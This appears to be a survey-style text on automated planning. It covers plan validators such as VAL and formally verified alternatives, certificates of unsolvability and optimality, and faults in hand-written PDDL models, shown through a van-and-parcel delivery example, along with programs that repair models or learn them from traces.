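When an action has a duration, VAL treats its start and end as two instantaneous actions. It also has to check the action's "over all" conditions after everything that happens in between. Small numerical differences can then affect whether a plan is valid. In the timed delivery plan, the second drive starts at minute 40.001 because the first one ends at minute 40. If a planner rounds its times to two decimal places, both become 40.00 and the plan becomes invalid.

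Continuous change is harder, because a condition can fail between two events. Howey and Long's example is a generator that has to run for 100 time units. It burns one unit of fuel per time unit and holds at most 60, so someone must top it up from two smaller tanks while it runs. Fuel flows out of a tank quickly at first and then more slowly. If the first tank starts to empty when the generator holds 55 units, the generator's fuel level t time units later is

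V(t) = 55 + t − 0.04t²

The tank is empty after 25 time units. The generator's level is 55 at both the start and the end, so a validator that checked only these two moments would accept the plan. In between, the level rises to 61.25, and the generator overflows from about t = 6.9 to t = 18.1.

VAL therefore has to find every moment at which a quantity crosses its limit, which means finding the roots of an equation. For polynomials, it uses a method guaranteed to find every root. Howey and Long proved that quantities follow polynomials if no rate of change depends on itself, directly or through other quantities, and the formulas don't divide by a changing quantity. A battery that charges more slowly as it fills doesn't meet this condition. The group needed such a model to plan the operations of the Mars lander Beagle 2, so they extended VAL to some exponential functions and began solving other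 equations approximately.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so no validator can be fully reliable in borderline cases. Howey and Long also doubted whether some technically valid plans should be accepted. Suppose a tank must either be less than half full or have its valve open, and the plan opens the valve at the exact moment the tank becomes half full. The condition is true throughout, but no real machine could time the action so precisely.

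For PDDL+, no program can check every plan. In *Expressive Power of PDDL+*, Fox and Long show that a chain of events can imitate any computer program. Whether a plan works can then depend on whether that program ever stops, which is undecidable.

### A validator with a proof

VAL is a large C++ program, and it can have errors too. *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions* (Abdulaziz and Lammich, 2018) presents an alternative built in Isabelle, a proof assistant. Isabelle users write definitions and proofs in a formal language, and a small core program checks every step of the proofs.

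They first defined what a valid plan is, for a part of PDDL that covers most competition problems. Their definition of applying an action takes 3 lines, compared with 75 in VAL and 23 in INVAL, a validator that Patrik Haslum wrote to follow the language's definition closely. The validators support different features, so the line counts are only a rough guide, but people can inspect a short definition more easily.

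The definition uses abstract mathematics that a computer can't run directly, so Abdulaziz and Lammich also wrote an efficient algorithm and proved that it accepts a plan exactly when the files are well formed and the plan is valid by the definition. Isabelle then turned the algorithm into a program. The proof doesn't cover the code that reads the PDDL files, so the validator could still misread one.

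The definition could also be wrong. To make this less likely, Abdulaziz and Lammich proved that it has expected properties, including Lifschitz's soundness condition for STRIPS. They also had to settle points that the standard leaves open. For example, PDDL's grammar allows "amphibian" to be declared as a subtype of "either car or boat". This could mean that every amphibian is both a car and a boat, or that each is one or the other. Existing validators seemed to differ on this, so they left the feature out.

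They compared the three validators on plans that Fast Downward had found for competition problems. VAL crashed on 111 of them. Outside the competition problems, they found more serious errors:

- VAL could confuse two different atoms. If an action required `(P OA OB)`, VAL accepted `(P O AOB)` instead. The two are identical once the spaces are removed. The authors used this to construct wrong plans that VAL accepted.
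- VAL sometimes rejected a valid plan that contained an action without preconditions.
- INVAL ran forever on some models in which types were subtypes of each other in a circle.

The first error is the most worrying, because a validator's main purpose is to reject wrong plans. It had not shown up on the competition problems, presumably because their object names don't run together in this way.

A proof of correctness often makes software slow. The paper cites a verified model checker that is about 400 times slower than SPIN, the unverified one that NASA used on Remote Agent. The paper's own validator did much better. The table gives the longest time any plan took in four domains where all three validators handled every plan.

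| Domain | Plans | VAL (s) | Verified validator (s) | INVAL (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics | 406 | 0.048 | 0.024 | 0.360 |
| Rover | 70 | 0.088 | 0.116 | 0.856 |
| Hiking | 38 | 0.004 | 0.012 | 0.564 |
| Visitall | 70 | 0.528 | 1.304 | 50.992 |

Abdulaziz and Koller (2022) later presented a formally verified validator for plans whose actions have durations, in *Formal Semantics and Formally Verified Validation for Temporal Planning*. VAL still covers much more of PDDL, including continuous change.

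### Proving that there is no plan

A user can check a plan by replaying its actions. If the planner instead reports that no plan exists, the user has nothing to replay, and a bug that makes the planner overlook some states would produce the same report.

In 2017, Salomé Eriksson, Gabriele Röger and Malte Helmert proposed that planners should output a certificate of unsolvability, which a separate program can check. Nicodemus (2026) explains the simplest kind in *Formalizing Unsolvability Certificates for Automated Planning in Lean 4*. This certificate is a set of states that contains the initial state but no goal state, and every action possible in one of its states leads to a state in the set.

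The delivery task has no solution if the author forgets the road from C back to B. Four states are enough for a certificate.

| State | Possible actions | Where they lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1. van at A, parcel at C | drive to B | State 2 |
| 2. van at B, parcel at C | drive to A, drive to C | States 1 and 3 |
| 3. van at C, parcel at C | load | State 4 |
| 4. van at C, parcel in van | unload | State 3 |

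The plan would have to start in state 1 and end with the parcel at A, but no action leads from a state in the table to one outside it. The check doesn't depend on how the planner found these states.

With a hundred parcels at C, the van could load any combination of them, and the table would need more than 10³⁰ rows. A certificate can instead describe the set with a formula. Here the formula would require that no parcel is at A or B, that no parcel is in the van while the van is at A or B, and that the van is never in two places. For a hundred parcels, that makes 403 short conditions. The last requirement is needed because the notation allows states with the van in two places, and from some of those an action would otherwise lead out of the set.

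If the planner writes its formula in a suitable form, the checking time is polynomial in the size of the task and the certificate. But Wang and Abdulaziz (2025), in *Formally Verified Certification of Unsolvability of Temporal Planning Problems*, point out that some certificates must be exponentially long unless NP = PSPACE, and that in practice certificates usually are that long unless someone designs them very carefully.

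It can also be hard to write one formula that describes everything a planner has ruled out, especially if the planner uses several heuristics. Eriksson, Röger and Helmert therefore developed a second system in 2018, which builds the argument in steps. States 3 and 4 lead only to each other, so a planner could first prove that they are dead, meaning that no plan passes through them. States 1 and 2 lead only to each other or to a dead state, so they are dead too. Since state 1 is the initial state, there is no plan.

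Eriksson's checker for these proofs, Helve, had a serious bug. One of its rules lets a proof that covers a set of actions apply to any subset of them. Helve must therefore check that the second set is a subset of the first, but a wrong variable name made it compare one set with itself, so the check always passed. As a result, a certificate could contain a trivial proof about the empty set of actions and extend it to every action. Helve rejected the simplest proof of this kind for another reason, but Nicodemus found that modified versions could make it accept some solvable tasks as unsolvable.

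Nicodemus found the bug while building a verified replacement in Lean, another proof assistant. The thesis proves that the rules are correct, but the replacement was still unfinished in January 2026.

### Proving that no plan is cheaper

Checking an optimal planner's answer also means checking that no plan has a lower cost. One way to certify this is to add a cost limit to the task and prove that the new task has no solution, but tracking the cost can vastly increase the number of states. Dold, Helmert and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Boolean Proof Logging for Optimal Classical Planning*, instead attach a minimum cost to each group of states. For the original delivery task, with both roads open in both directions, such a certificate could look like this.

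| State | Cost so far is at least |
|---|---|
| parcel at C, van at A | 0 |
| parcel at C, van at B | 1 |
| parcel at C, van at C | 2 |
| parcel in van, van at C | 3 |
| parcel in van, van at B | 4 |
| parcel in van, van at A | 5 |
| parcel at B, van at B | 5 |
| any other state | 6 |

Each action costs 1. The checker needs three proofs: that the initial state fits the table at cost 0, that no action leads from a state that fits to one that doesn't, and that every goal state has a minimum of at least 6. Together they imply that no plan has fewer than six actions. VAL can confirm that the six-action plan works, so that plan is optimal.

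A planner that uses A* can write most of this proof while it searches. It records the cost of reaching each state it has explored. For the other states, the heuristic has to supply a proof that the goal is too far away. Dold and colleagues showed how to do this for the maximum heuristic and for one kind of abstraction, and calculated that it would slow the search by only a constant factor. They expect the method to work for many other heuristics but haven't proved it. According to Nicodemus, nobody had implemented it by January 2026, so its practical overhead is unknown.

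### Verified planners

A more direct approach is to prove the planner itself correct. This takes a great deal of work, and every improvement to the planner would require a new proof. Abdulaziz and Kurz (2020), in *Formally Verified SAT-Based AI Planning*, verified only the step, also used in SATPLAN, that translates a planning task into a logical formula. An ordinary SAT solver can then search for a solution, and a verified checker can confirm its answer. SAT solvers suit this approach because their annual competition has required them to produce certificates for years.

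The resulting planner could handle standard benchmarks of reasonable size. Tests using it also showed that a leading SAT-based planner sometimes wrongly reported that no plan of a certain length existed. VAL could not have caught these errors because there was no plan to check.

Even a correct answer of this kind covers only one plan length. To conclude that a task has no plan, the planner needs an upper limit on the length of a shortest plan. The delivery task has 12 reachable states, so the limit is 11 actions.

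Wang and Abdulaziz are extending the approach to actions with durations. They translate the task into timed automata, which are diagrams of states with clocks attached. They have proved in Isabelle that any plan for the task would appear as a path through the automata, so if a verified checker confirms that no such path exists, the task has no plan. They still have to prove that their definition of a plan agrees with the one in Abdulaziz and Koller's validator. The method also can't certify the answers of existing temporal planners, because it replaces them with a different solver.

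### What the checkers take for granted

The existing checkers for unsolvability certificates start from the list of concrete actions that Fast Downward produces by grounding the task, not from the PDDL itself. If an error in Fast Downward removed the drive from C to B, a planner could produce a valid certificate for the wrong task. *Towards a Certifying Grounder* (Van Caudenberg, Cantero and colleagues, 2026) presents a prototype that records every step of grounding so that a separate program can check it. Checking added only a small multiple of the grounding time. The prototype works on problems in first-order logic, and the idea would have to be adapted to PDDL.

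Even then, every check would start from the files that a person wrote. A verified checker would accept the four-state certificate even though the real van could drive home along the road missing from those files.

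## A faulty delivery model: how hand-written models go wrong

Model validation checks that the model describes the real domain and what its users want, which a plan validator does not check. Small faults deliberately added to the delivery example show how little evidence a modeller may have of a fault.

### Same plan, different faults

Suppose the author forgets one line of the unload action, the one that requires the van to be where the parcel comes out:

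```
(:action unload
  :parameters (?p - parcel ?v - van ?x - place)
  :precondition (in ?p ?v)
  :effect (and (not (in ?p ?v)) (parcel-at ?p ?x)))
```

The planner now returns a plan with four actions instead of six: drive from A to B, drive from B to C, load at C, unload at A. The parcel jumps from C to A while the van stays at C. Any correct validator accepts this plan, because each action's preconditions, as written in the file, are true when the action is applied.

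Now suppose the unload action is correct, but the drive action doesn't delete the van's old position. After two drives the van is at A, B and C at once, so it can load at C and unload at A without driving back. The planner returns the same four actions. They also form the relaxed plan that FF uses for its estimate, which ignores delete effects by design.

In another faulty version, the actions are correct but the problem file lists each road in only one direction, from A to B and from B to C. The planner finds no plan, just as it found none when only the road from C to B was missing. It would also find none if the load action failed to put the parcel in the van.

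The four-action plan is obviously nonsense when there is only one parcel, but with 50 parcels and several hundred actions, a dispatcher might notice only that the plan is short. Optimal planners are especially likely to exploit such faults, because they search for the best plan the model allows and a loophole often saves an action.

A second test task, in which the van starts at C next to the parcel, separates the two faults that produced the same plan.

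| Model | Shortest plan, van starts at A | Shortest plan, van starts at C |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 6 actions | 4 actions |
| Unload doesn't require the van | 4 actions | 2 actions |
| Drive keeps the old position | 4 actions | 4 actions |
| Roads in one direction only | No plan | No plan |

When the van starts at C, it has never been at A, so the missing delete effect does no harm. A modeller who tried only this task would find nothing wrong with the drive action.

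### Where the faults come from

The people who know a domain best rarely write PDDL. Lin, Grastien and colleagues (2025) argue in *Told You That Will Not Work* that a modeller has to be an expert in both planning and the area being modelled, and that this is why planning has so few applications outside universities. A courier explaining unloading to a programmer may not mention that the van has to be at the delivery address, so the programmer may leave that precondition out of the model.

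Even an expert in both can't list everything a real action needs, because the list has no natural end. John McCarthy called this the qualification problem. To drive from A to B, the van needs a road, but also fuel, air in its tyres, a driver with the key, and no fallen tree in the way. Each condition also adds work for the modeller. If the drive action requires an atom "tyres in order", every problem file has to include that atom for every van, because PDDL treats a missing atom as false. Forgetting it for one van leaves that van unable to move. Modellers therefore leave some conditions out, and whoever carries out the plan has to deal with problems such as a flat tyre.

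Every forgotten side effect is also an error, because STRIPS assumes that an action changes only the facts listed in its effects. If the company hitches a trailer to the van and nobody revises the drive action, the trailer stays at A in the model while the real one travels to C.

Other faults come from choosing the wrong level of detail. The delivery model leaves out sizes, which doesn't matter for one parcel but would for a piano. Lin and colleagues point to robotics, where a planning model usually leaves out the geometry. A plan can then include picking up a block that the robot's arm can't reach, and the problem shows up only when a motion planner or the robot itself tries the action.

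Modelers also shape models to suit a particular planner. If the planner doesn't accept negative preconditions, they have to add atoms such as "yard free", and if a later action doesn't update the atom, the model has a fault with no counterpart in the real yard. *On the Robustness of Domain-Independent Planning Engines* (2019) adds that planners also depend on how models are written, since most were designed for rather simple models that planning experts had written with efficiency in mind. A newcomer's model may be correct and still cause these planners to fail.

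Finally, there is usually nothing formal to check the model against. The requirements may be in experts' heads, in diagrams or in ordinary prose.

### What is known about modellers' mistakes

Experts make mistakes in even the smallest models, as with the doors in the 1971 STRIPS paper and the briefcase in the PDDL manual. For larger models, the best figures on effort come from single projects. Smith and colleagues, for example, recorded such figures while testing Remote Agent's planner.

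There is little broader evidence about the mistakes modellers make. In *Knowledge engineering tools in planning*, Shah, Chrpa and colleagues compared three strategies for turning a written description of requirements into a model, but they did not study how often modellers go wrong. Lin, Grastien and Bercher (2023), in *Towards Automated Modeling Assistance*, knew of no collection of faulty planning models on which to test a repair program, so they made one by damaging good models at random. Sleath and Bercher (2023), in *Detecting AI Planning Modelling Mistakes*, instead listed possible errors, published 56 faulty models and tried well-known planning tools on them. No tool found every error, and none found everything another tool found and more. The right answer is known when faults are planted, but planted faults do not show which mistakes people make most often.

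The field has held competitions in writing models as well as in solving them. The International Competition on Knowledge Engineering for Planning and Scheduling has run several times, and the 2009 competition was for tools that produce a planning model from a notation closer to the application. McCluskey, Vaquero and Vallati (2017) report in *Engineering Knowledge for Automated Planning* that most teams in the 2016 competition used only text editors, and that some didn't know specialised tools existed. The competition also attracted far fewer entrants than the one for planners, and they conclude from this that the planning community underestimates the importance of modelling.

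### Five kinds of quality

McCluskey and colleagues tried to define what makes a planning model good. They treated the model as a formal specification and compared it with the requirements of the application.

| Property | What it demands | A delivery model that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Some possible world fits everything in the model | Loading requires the parcel to be at x and not to be at x |
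| Accuracy | Everything in the model is true of the real domain | Unloading works without the van |
| Completeness | The plans the model allows are exactly the acceptable ones | Roads in one direction only, so the six-action plan is missing |
| Adequacy | The language can express the requirements | Basic PDDL, for parcels that must arrive within three hours |
| Operationality | The chosen planner finds an acceptable plan with the time and memory available | A correct model on which the planner runs out of memory |

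Only consistency can be checked without knowing the application. To check accuracy, McCluskey and colleagues propose translating each concrete action's preconditions and effects into statements about the application, then asking whether someone could actually perform the action if the preconditions were true, and whether the effects would follow if they did. The faulty unload action fails the first test because nobody can unload the parcel at A when it is in the van and the van is at C.

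A model can be incomplete because it is too loose or too strict. The missing precondition allows an unacceptable plan, and the missing roads rule out an acceptable one. A complete model can still be inaccurate, for instance if it describes refuelling wrongly but the company's delivery tasks never include a filling station.

Operationality depends on the planner and the computer as well as the model, and even an operating system update can change it. The order of elements in a file can also affect how fast a planner runs. In work on urban traffic control, a more efficient encoding considerably widened the range of problems the same planner could solve.

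These definitions make it easier to say what is wrong with a model, but they don't provide a test. McCluskey and colleagues acknowledge that checking accuracy is informal whenever the requirements are informal. Formalised requirements can also contain mistakes. Vallati and McCluskey (2021), in *A Quality Framework for Automated Planning Knowledge Models*, still described quality as not well understood.

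### Editors, invariants and tests

Most software for modellers deals with a file's syntax rather than its meaning. Editors such as the one at Planning.Domains highlight syntax and complete names, but would accept all the faulty delivery files. A plug-in for that editor finds actions that can never apply, which usually result from a modelling error, but it would miss these faults because every action schema in the faulty versions can still be used. itSIMPLE generates PDDL from diagrams, which helps people who don't know the language, but if a diagram omits the van's presence, the generated model will omit it too.

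An invariant is a condition that should be true in every state, such as "the van is in exactly one place". PDDL has no direct way to declare one, which McCluskey and colleagues blame for many avoidable bugs, so the modeller has to state it in another notation. A program can then check each action schema against it separately. The faulty drive action adds a new position without deleting the old one, so it fails the check before anyone has written a task. The same fault would also show up in Fast Downward's internal version of the task, because the planner could no longer combine the van's positions into one variable.

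Checking invariants doesn't reveal the faulty unload action, because the states before and after the parcel's jump are both valid and only the step between them is impossible. After the jump, the van is at C and the parcel is at A, which is one of the 12 states that the correct model can also reach.

A model checker, like the one NASA used on Remote Agent, can look for forbidden states, but larger planning models have far too many states to check. Its result also applies to only one initial state, whereas a planning model has to work for many. A planner can do the same job with less searching if the modeller gives it the forbidden condition as a goal. With the goal "van at A and van at B", the correct model yields no plan, but the model with the faulty drive action yields a plan with one action, drive from A to B, which shows the modeller where the fault is.

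*Planning Task Shielding* (Pozanco, Totis and colleagues, 2026) builds on this idea. Once a planner has found a plan that reaches a forbidden state, the paper's methods change the actions until no such plan exists, and try to make as few changes as possible. But a repair with few changes isn't always sensible. Making the drive action delete the van's old position takes one change. Removing the new position from the action's effects also takes one change and also keeps the van from being in two places, but the van can then never leave A.

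Modellers can also write test suites, as programmers do. A positive test is a plan that should work, such as the six-action delivery, and a negative test is a plan that should fail at a certain step, such as the four-action one. Positive tests alone can't reveal that a model allows plans it shouldn't. The six-action plan remains valid even if unloading doesn't require the van or the van leaves copies of itself behind.

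If a trusted model of the domain already exists, a program can generate both kinds of test. In *Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation*, Oswald, Obolensky and colleagues (2026) take plans from each of two models and try them in the other. The new model is too strict if the trusted model's plans fail in it, and too loose if its own plans fail in the trusted model. This is useful for judging software that writes models, but a company with a trusted model of its deliveries doesn't need a second one.

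### Repairing the unload action

Since about 2021, researchers have written programs that use failed tests to propose corrections to a model. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (2026) summarises a 2025 survey by Bercher, Sreedharan and Vallati, which distinguishes repairing a flawed model from learning one from scratch. The survey sorts repair methods by what the corrected model must achieve, such as making a task solvable, or allowing certain plans and excluding others.

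The method Lin and colleagues published in 2025 takes positive and negative plans. For each negative plan, the user also specifies which action should fail first. The program may add or remove preconditions or effects, and looks for the smallest set of changes that satisfies every test.

Take the model with the faulty unload action, and give the program two tests. The six-action plan must work, and the four-action plan must fail at its last step, "unload at A". The program replays both. The six-action plan works, but so does the other one, so the program lists the single changes that would make its last step fail. They include these four:

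| Change | Does the four-action plan fail at step 4? | Does the six-action plan still work? |
|---|---|---|
| Unload also requires the van at x | Yes | Yes |
| Unload also requires the parcel at x | Yes | No, the parcel is in the van |
| Unload also requires the parcel not to be in the van | Yes | No, unloading becomes impossible |
| Load no longer puts the parcel in the van | Yes | No, there is nothing to unload |

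The program can't use the names to rule out the three silly changes. It picks one change, applies it and replays the tests. If it picks the second, the six-action plan fails, and the program records that keeping this change would require at least one other change. It then looks again for the smallest set of changes that meets all the requirements recorded so far. It eventually returns the first change, the only one that passes both tests on its own.

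The same two tests also let the program repair the model in which driving doesn't delete the van's old position. It finds that the drive action should delete "van at x". The modeller doesn't have to know which of the two faults caused the absurd plan.

The positive plan fails at the drive from C to B because roads are missing from the problem file, and the program can change only actions, not that file. One of the smallest repairs removes the requirement that there be a road, so the van can drive straight from A to C. Another makes driving from x to y create a road from y to x. Both repairs satisfy the test but are wrong. Some newer methods, including one by Welt and colleagues from 2025, can also change the initial state.

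### How well repair works

The 2023 version of the program used only positive plans. Lin and colleagues ran it on 5,460 damaged models, each with one plan, and it repaired all but one of them within half a second. About 73 per cent of the changes it proposed undid a planted error. They warn against reading too much into this figure, since a real modeller doesn't know what the errors are and can only judge whether a proposed change looks right.

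For the 2025 version, Lin and colleagues introduced errors into 15 competition domains, making some actions too loose and others too strict. When given negative plans as well as positive ones, the program corrected more of these errors in 14 of the 15 domains, and the average rose from 26 to about 44 per cent. Lin and colleagues also report that a larger share of the proposed changes was correct in more than half of the domains, but their table shows an increase in only five, no change in three and a decrease in seven. They attribute the decreases to chance, because the program picks arbitrarily among repairs of the same size.

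Negative plans made the clearest difference in three models damaged by hand. One was missing the requirement that a block be clear before the arm lifts it. The new program corrected every error in all three models. The older one found nothing to repair in two of them, because every good plan still worked.

So a repaired model can pass all its tests and still contain more than half of its original errors, because the tests may never exercise a faulty action and the smallest repair isn't always the right one. Better tests would help, but somebody has to supply them. *A Constraint Formulation for Domain Repair with Ground or Lifted Test Plans* (Beriachvili and Bit-Monnot, 2026) reduces this work by letting the user leave gaps in a positive plan, such as "drive to C, load, drive somewhere, unload at A". The repaired model has to allow at least one way of filling the gaps. The paper's program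 was much faster than an earlier one for such plans, but it never adds preconditions, so it couldn't correct the unload action.

Finding a smallest repair is NP-complete even when the model has no variables and all the plans are negative. This is still easier than planning, because the tests fix the order of the actions and the program only has to replay them. The problem gets harder when users want to state general rules. A van can drive back and forth any number of times, so a loose model may allow infinitely many bad plans, which no list can contain. Sheng and Bercher (2026), in *Complexity Results for Fixing Classical Models Using LTL*, let the modeller describe patterns in a temporal logic, for example that a robot never picks up a second object before it has dropped the first. They study how hard it is to decide whether a given number of changes is enough.

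| What the modeller supplies | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Lists of plans that must work or must fail | NP-complete |
| Patterns whose plans must all work or all fail, up to a fixed length | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, between NP and PSPACE |
| The same, without a limit on length | PSPACE-complete |
| A rule that every plan must obey | PSPACE-complete |

Checking a rule like the one in the last row is as hard as planning, because it means finding out whether the model allows any plan that breaks the rule.

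### Repairs that use the names

A person who reads the word "unload" knows the van has to be there. The symbolic repair programs ignore names, but language models can use them. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, gave 12 of the damaged competition domains to language models that anyone can download. They scored each repair by F₁, which combines the share of proposed changes that are correct with the share of errors found. The best language model, GLM 5.2, scored 0.87 without seeing any test plans, compared with 0.49 for the symbolic program.

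Its repairs were less dependable. They satisfied 82 per cent of the tests on average, and only 6 per cent in a domain based on a card game, whereas the symbolic program satisfies every test by design. With the test plans in the prompt, the best model reached 92 per cent. These figures come from one run per domain. The undamaged originals have also been online for years, so the models may have memorised some of the answers. A validator can at least replay the tests on a proposed repair and reject the repair if any test fails.

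*ALPSBench* (2026) reduces the memory problem by using 24 new domains. All nine language models tested got considerably worse at detecting faulty actions when the prompt was less specific about what to look for. This is an obstacle in practice because a dispatcher with an absurd plan usually can't say which action is to blame.

A robot sometimes has to act before anyone knows which repair is right. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* therefore scores the decisions made while several repairs still fit the evidence, rather than the repaired model. For example, if a van has failed to get from C to B, the road may be closed or the van may be too heavy for it. In either case, the van can still deliver the parcel by taking a longer road that is open to heavy vehicles.

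## ARMS, LOCM and SAM: learning a model from observed plans

Repair programs start from a model that somebody has written. A delivery company may have no model but may have years of records showing which van loaded which parcel, and where. Since the 1990s, researchers have written programs that learn planning models from such records.

ARMS, LOCM and SAM take as input a set of traces, which are recorded sequences of actions, with or without the states between them. They search for action schemas that explain the traces. Each action's preconditions must have been true when the agent used it, and its effects must account for everything that changed. Finding these schemas is harder when the traces contain less information.

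| What the program sees | Loading at C in the delivery example | Methods |
|---|---|---|
| Every action and every state | "load at C", with the full state before and after | SAM |
| Every action and few states | "load at C", with a full state only at the start of the trace | ARMS |
| Actions only | "load at C" | LOCM, SIFT |
| Actions and unreliable states | "load at C", with the van's position sometimes wrong | AMAN |
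| Images | A picture before the step and another after it | Latplan, ROSAME |
| The shape of the state graph | An arrow marked "load" between two unmarked points | Bonet and Geffner's method |

Many models can fit even complete traces of successful plans. Like positive tests, these traces can't show that a model allows actions it shouldn't, so a model with the right effects and no preconditions also fits them. A learning program therefore needs a principle for choosing among the models that fit.

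### SAM: keep every condition that always held

Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, choose the most cautious model. Their program, SAM, knows the predicates and sees every state and action. It begins by assuming that an action has no effects and requires everything that one can say about its parameters, including contradictory conditions such as "van at x" and "van not at x". It then goes through every use of the action in the traces and applies two rules:

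- If a condition was false just before the action, it isn't a precondition.
- If something changed during the action, the change is an effect.

Suppose the company also records which places have a loading ramp, and that C has one but B doesn't. The first trace is the six-step delivery, with one load at C. In a second trace, the van loads a parcel at B.

| Condition for loading at x | First trace, at C | Second trace, at B | Still a precondition? |
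|---|---|---|---|
| Van at x | True | True | Yes |
| Parcel at x | True | True | Yes |
| Parcel not in van | True | True | Yes |
| Ramp at x | True | False | No |

The first trace removes the four opposite conditions and gives the correct effects. The only real fault left is the ramp condition, which would stop a planner from fetching anything from B, and the second trace removes it. The condition "parcel not in van" stays but is harmless, since a parcel lying at x is never in the van. If the company didn't record ramps, one trace would be enough to learn the load action.

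The roads in the PDDL version of the delivery example cause a similar problem. They all run in both directions, so SAM learns that a van may drive from x to y only if there is also a road from y to x. SAM drops this condition only when a trace includes a drive down a one-way street.

Plans made with SAM's model always work in the real domain, as long as SAM's assumptions hold. A real precondition was true every time the agent used the action, so SAM never removes it, and therefore can't produce the unload action that works without the van. SAM can miss an effect only if it was already true before every observed use. For example, loading might also shut the van's rear door, but the door may have been shut already each time. SAM then doesn't list the effect, but it does require the door to be shut, so its model still predicts the next state correctly.

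The price of this safety is that some solvable tasks have no plan in the learned model. Juba and colleagues prove that no other safe model consistent with the same traces allows any plan that SAM's model rules out. They also prove that SAM needs at most

m ≥ (1/ε) · (2k ln 3 + ln(1/δ))

traces for the learned model to miss no more than a fraction ε of future tasks, with probability at least 1 − δ. The number k counts the statements that one can make about each action's parameters, added up over all the actions. A precondition can require each statement to be true, require it to be false or ignore it, and effects offer the same three choices, so there are 3²ᵏ possible models. A model that fails on more than a fraction ε of tasks is consistent with m random traces with probability at most (1 − ε)ᵐ. The formula makes m large enough for all such models together.

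In the PDDL delivery file, k is 14, with six for driving and four each for loading and unloading. With ε and δ both at 5 per cent, 676 traces are enough, however many vans, parcels and places there are. Juba and colleagues' logistics example has k = 6 and needs 324. The bound depends on future tasks resembling past ones. If the company expands into a town full of one-way streets, its plans will still be safe, but a planner using the model may fail to find plans for many of the new deliveries.

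In experiments on 12 competition domains, SAM needed far fewer traces than the bound. One trace was enough in every domain except Parking, which took two. FAMA, an earlier program without a safety guarantee, needed up to four. However, the experimenters stopped adding traces when the learned model matched the true one, and a company without a true model can't tell when to stop.

SAM also assumes that actions are deterministic and have no conditional effects, and that no action uses the same object for two parameters. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) relaxes the assumption about conditional effects. Juba and colleagues themselves relax the one about repeated objects, but the resulting PDDL model can be exponentially large.

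The hardest assumption to meet is that the recorded states are complete and correct. SAM drops a precondition after one counterexample, so if the van's tracker fails during one unloading, SAM returns an unload action that doesn't require the van to be present. AMAN, from 2013, handles unreliable records by learning statistical relationships between actions and changes of state, but it can't guarantee safe plans.

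Records of failed attempts would also help, as negative tests do in model repair. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) includes failed attempts as negative examples.

### ARMS: explain why actions occur together

Few companies record the complete state after every action. ARMS, which Yang, Wu and Jiang (2007) present in *Learning action models from plan examples using weighted MAX-SAT*, needs only the types and predicates and each plan's initial state, goal and actions. It can also use any recorded intermediate states.

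ARMS looks for pairs of actions that often occur in the same plan and share objects, and assumes that there is a reason for this. In the delivery example, loading and unloading often involve the same parcel and van, and the predicate that connects a parcel to a van is "parcel in van". ARMS considers three explanations:

- Loading adds "parcel in van", and unloading requires it.
- Both actions require it, and loading doesn't delete it.
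- Loading deletes it, and unloading adds it back.

ARMS assumes that an action deletes only facts it requires, so under the second and third explanations the parcel would have to be in the van before loading. But the parcel starts at C and no earlier action involves it, so the whole plan works only under the first explanation.

Real traces produce hundreds or thousands of such constraints, and some of them conflict. ARMS weights each constraint, giving more weight to those based on frequent pairs or observed facts. It then uses a weighted MAX-SAT solver, which looks for the true-or-false choices that satisfy constraints with the greatest total weight. The resulting model is a best guess and may fail to explain some of the plans.

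Yang and colleagues tested ARMS on six domains from the 2002 planning competition, with 160 plans for learning and 40 for testing. They measured the share of learned preconditions that were false when the test plans needed them to be true. It was zero in the air-travel domain Zenotravel, 5 per cent in Driverlog, about 19 per cent in Depots, 47 per cent in Freecell and 67 per cent in Rover. Learning from 160 plans instead of 32 made little difference, but recording more of the states between actions helped.

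This measure doesn't penalise missing preconditions, because a precondition that isn't in the model can't be false. It can also fail to detect wrong effects. In the model ARMS learned for Depots, loading a crate puts it into the truck but also leaves it at its old place. Yang and colleagues hadn't yet tried planning with the learned models, and they expected experts to edit the models first.

### LOCM and SIFT: actions alone

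LOCM can learn a model without even being given the predicates. *Acquiring planning domain models using LOCM* (Cresswell, McCluskey and West, 2013) assumes that every object of a type goes through the same set of states and that actions move it from one state to another. With this assumption, LOCM can learn from log lines such as "load parcel1 van1 C".

Only loading and unloading involve a parcel, and over many deliveries they alternate. LOCM therefore gives parcels two states, one between loading and unloading and one between unloading and the next loading. It then looks for objects that stay the same between consecutive actions. A parcel always comes out of the van it went into, so the first state becomes "in van v". The next loading always happens where the last unloading did, so the second becomes "at place x".

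This works only if the traces include several vans. With a single van, the van that unloads a parcel is always the one that next loads it, so LOCM would also attach a van to every waiting parcel. If the learned model were applied to a larger fleet, only the van that delivered a parcel could collect it again.

LOCM also can't learn facts that never change, such as which roads exist. Its delivery model would let the van drive straight from A to C, and the user would have to add the roads by hand.

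Cresswell and colleagues tried LOCM on five domains. It learned correct models of Blocks World from about 300 actions and of changing a car's tyre from about 2,000. In Driverlog, its model didn't distinguish trucks with a driver from trucks without one, because a single diagram had to cover both a truck's position and its driver. LOCM also failed on the competition's version of Freecell, but did better with a version based on logs of people playing the card game on a computer. There it inferred a hidden object, in effect the player's hand, because picking up and putting down a card always alternate.

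The Freecell model still needed three hand-written lines about which actions depend on fixed relations between cards. With these, the program collected 88 of the 96 allowed ways to stack one card on another in a column. The missing eight put an ace on a two, which is legal but never useful, so no player had done it. Random sequences of actions would have covered more of the rules, but a company can't practically send its vans out at random to produce them.

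LOCM relies on rules of thumb, with no clear account of when it works. SIFT, from *Learning Lifted STRIPS Models from Action Traces Alone* (2024), learns from the same kind of input and comes with a proof. It tests possible predicates one at a time, each defined only by the actions that change it. It assumes that no action adds an atom that is already true or deletes one that is already false, so each change to an atom must reverse the previous one. For example, if the van arrives at B twice, SIFT rejects a predicate that changes only when the van arrives somewhere, because the atom for B would have to become true twice without becoming false in between. A predicate that becomes true on arrival and false on departure passes the test and represents "van at x".

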